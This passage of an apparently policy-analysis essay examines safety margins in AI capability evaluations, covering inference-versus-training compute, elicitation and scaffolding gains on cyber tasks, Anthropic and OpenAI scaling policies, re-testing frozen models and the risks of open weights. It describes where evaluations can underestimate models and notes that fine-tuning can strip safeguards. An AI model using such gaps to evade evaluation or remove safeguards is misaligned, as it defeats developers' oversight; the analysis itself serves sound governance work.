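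In an August 2026 analysis, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla responds to the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that developers could get round limits on training by spending their compute on inference. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training-compute thresholds remain useful, because models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget and extra tokens brought diminishing returns for models from every period. The analysis was written during a fellowship at MIRI and doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's views.

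The earlier estimate, that a tenth of the training compute requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, which is only 14 times as many (1.2 orders of magnitude).

The error matters when extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. Ord worries that inference could make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as capable as one trained with 10^27. That would take about 16,000 times as much inference if each order of magnitude of training requires 1.4 orders of inference to match, but about 3,000 times as much if it requires 1.2 (using the unrounded token counts). Neither figure is a forecast, because extra inference may stop substituting for training long before that point, and most of the training figures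 for closed models are themselves estimates.

#### Do the returns run out?

Diminishing returns do not imply a plateau. Suppose each doubling of the token budget adds 5 points to a model's score. Going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds 5 points for 1 million extra tokens, while going from 25 million to 50 million adds the same 5 points for 25 million extra. The return per token has fallen by 96%, but an attacker with enough money can keep raising the score.

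Ruiloba Portilla also reports that performance stops rising beyond a certain number of tokens. The method can't establish this for any one model. It groups results from many models by the number of tokens used, then averages the ten best scores in each group, so different models determine different parts of the curve.

Suppose a strong model scores 70% with 100,000 tokens and 80% with 300,000, and nobody tests it with a larger budget. A weaker model scores 50% with 300,000 tokens and 60% with 1 million. A line through the best score at each budget rises from 70% to 80% and then falls to 60%, even though each model scored higher with more tokens.

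The choice of benchmarks matters too. The main curves were based on GPQA-Diamond, a mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. The token counts appear to be totals for a whole benchmark, so 1.6 million tokens would be only about 8,000 for each of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions.

In the cyber tests described earlier, by contrast, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens per CTF, and three of five were still improving at 100 million tokens on a cyber range. Those totals include text that the agents reread, so they aren't directly comparable with the MIRI figures. But the cyber results compare the same models at different budgets, on tasks where an agent can test its ideas, so they are much better evidence about cyberattack. They give no reason to assume that a frozen model's gains will soon stop.

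Part of the analysis avoids the problem of mixed models by comparing gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI released both open-weight models on the same day and trained the larger one with about nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much for each increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on at least one other benchmark, but the larger one tended to have the advantage on harder tests. If cyberattacks follow the same pattern, a limit on training would also limit how much attackers gain from inference. The comparison used only two reasoning settings for each model and didn't measure cyberattack capability.

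Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the analysis leaves out repeated attempts, and the data are too limited to show whether diminishing returns are becoming weaker. The analysis also raises a risk that no scaffolding margin covers, which is that existing models could use extra inference to write high-quality training data for a better model of similar size. Falling prices make this easier. The cost of reaching a given score on one index of AI ability fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Part of that fall came from newer models that do the same work more cheaply, so a halt on training would probably slow the decline.

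### What current rules ask for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a history of the company's rules, which have moved away from numerical margins. The first version, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scaling between current models and a capability threshold. It also set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. Anthropic dropped both numbers in 2024.

Anthropic gave its reasons in a review of the policy's first year, on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It said that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as choosing the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

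A sixfold buffer may have been too small in any case. Suppose a company tests its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing. Just before the next test, growth in effective compute could have used up a factor of four of the buffer, leaving only 6/4, or 1.5, for better elicitation. Many of the single techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than that on at least one benchmark.

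The first policy had another margin in its scoring. As Davidson and colleagues describe it, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as reached if the model passed at least half the tasks. A model that succeeded 10% of the time on half the tasks, and never on the others, would have reached the threshold with an average success rate of 5%. This lenient pass mark is easy to apply, but it is unclear how much later progress it covers.

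Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), now superseded, came closer to the idea of headroom used here. It required testers to show that they couldn't get dangerous results with the resources of realistic attackers, including scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompts. Testers also had to assume that attackers might steal the weights, and informally forecast how much elicitation would improve before the next full test. The policy allowed for later improvements that a moderately resourced group could make, but excluded "surprising advances", which are the cases where a margin is needed most.

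The table compares these policies with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Policy | Margin for later gains | Assumed effort | When to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Sixfold in scaling | 1% of compute for elicitation | Every three months |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Informal forecast | Realistic attackers | After a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No number | Depends on the threat | Risk Report every three to six months |
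| OpenAI, 2025 | No number | The attacker in each threat scenario, with the best available scaffolds | "As needed" |

The table of thresholds in Anthropic's 2026 policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not cyberattacks. The 2025 version didn't include cyberattacks either, though it listed cyber operations as a capability to keep assessing. There is therefore no threshold from which to measure a cyber safety margin.

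OpenAI has cyber thresholds. In its framework, it asks testers to use a model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings, and to treat the result as a lower bound. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account but doesn't say how large an allowance it makes, so an outsider can't tell whether a model that scores just below a threshold would count as safe.

In practice, OpenAI has acted cautiously instead of setting a numerical margin. It says it plans and evaluates as though each new model could reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in Astra, which was still unreleased. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the "Critical" threshold.

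OpenAI had begun to act between those dates. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), from 18 August, reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, partly because of the early evidence about Astra, and announced changes to the framework. Acting when a company can't rule out a danger works like a margin, because the company responds before the danger is proven. But this margin gave OpenAI less than four weeks between the warning and the confirmation, and outsiders can't check in advance when the company will use it.

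Google DeepMind's researchers leave open how much elicitation is enough. Governments have begun to set rules, including the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit both. Unlike the company's Preparedness Framework, it depends on compute thresholds set in law. These thresholds classify models by the compute used to train them, so a better scaffold can make a model more dangerous without changing its legal category.

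### Re-testing a frozen model

A margin can be much smaller if someone tests the model again. It then has to cover only the gains that people might make before the next test, plus those they make while the developer responds. In symbols,

M = H(e, d + r)

where d is the time between tests and r is the time the response takes.

Suppose that better scaffolds add one percentage point a month to a frozen model's score and that the danger threshold is 60%. If the developer tests the model every six months and needs a month to respond, the margin is 7 points, so the developer can wait until the score reaches 53% before acting. If nobody will test the model again for three years, the margin is 37 points and the developer has to act at 23%.

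Real gains are less steady. Palisade's scaffold for GPT-4o took weeks to build and added as much as 42 points on its set of CTFs, more than a 7-point margin would have covered. Testers should therefore also repeat a test soon after someone publishes a much better method or a new tool. They need to rerun the old scaffold alongside the new one, on both old and fresh tasks, to check that a higher score comes from better elicitation. They can't test methods that companies and states keep private, so some margin has to remain for those.

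Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new full assessment once six months of better elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the model had no further training. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no measure of how much those methods add. Under the 2026 policy, each Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic offers to the public, including old ones. The policy calls for evidence about each model's abilities but doesn't require a new test with the latest scaffolds.

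A new test is useful only if the developer can act on the result. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can restrict features, limit usage, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy also provided for deleting the weights if nothing less would be safe enough. These measures make a smaller margin reasonable because the company can respond if its estimate proves wrong, but they fail if someone has stolen the weights.

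### Once the weights are public

After a developer publishes a model's weights, r has no limit, because the developer can't recall the copies. The margin chosen before release must therefore cover everything people will do with the model for as long as it remains useful. In the earlier example, a developer that tested every six months could let a closed model reach 53%. An open model with the same threshold would have to stay below 25% to allow for ten specialists and two years of progress, and lower still to allow for a longer period.

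The margin also has to allow for more effort when a model is open, because people can fine-tune it, and headroom in the strict sense covers only part of that risk. OpenAI's framework calls for testers to fine-tune a model if the company plans to release its weights, and treats the release as a reason for a new assessment. Anthropic's 2025 policy noted that fine-tuning can probably remove safeguards easily, and that tests of those safeguards may be impossible to pass once the weights are out.

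Re-testing an open model can still provide a warning. If a new scaffold lets the model break into a common type of system, defenders can start repairing those systems, and developers can delay the release of similar models. Tests of closed models can provide an earlier warning, since AISI found that recent open-weight models matched closed ones on cyber tasks after four to seven months. A halt on training by all developers would preserve that warning time only if it began before the weights of a sufficiently capable model became public.
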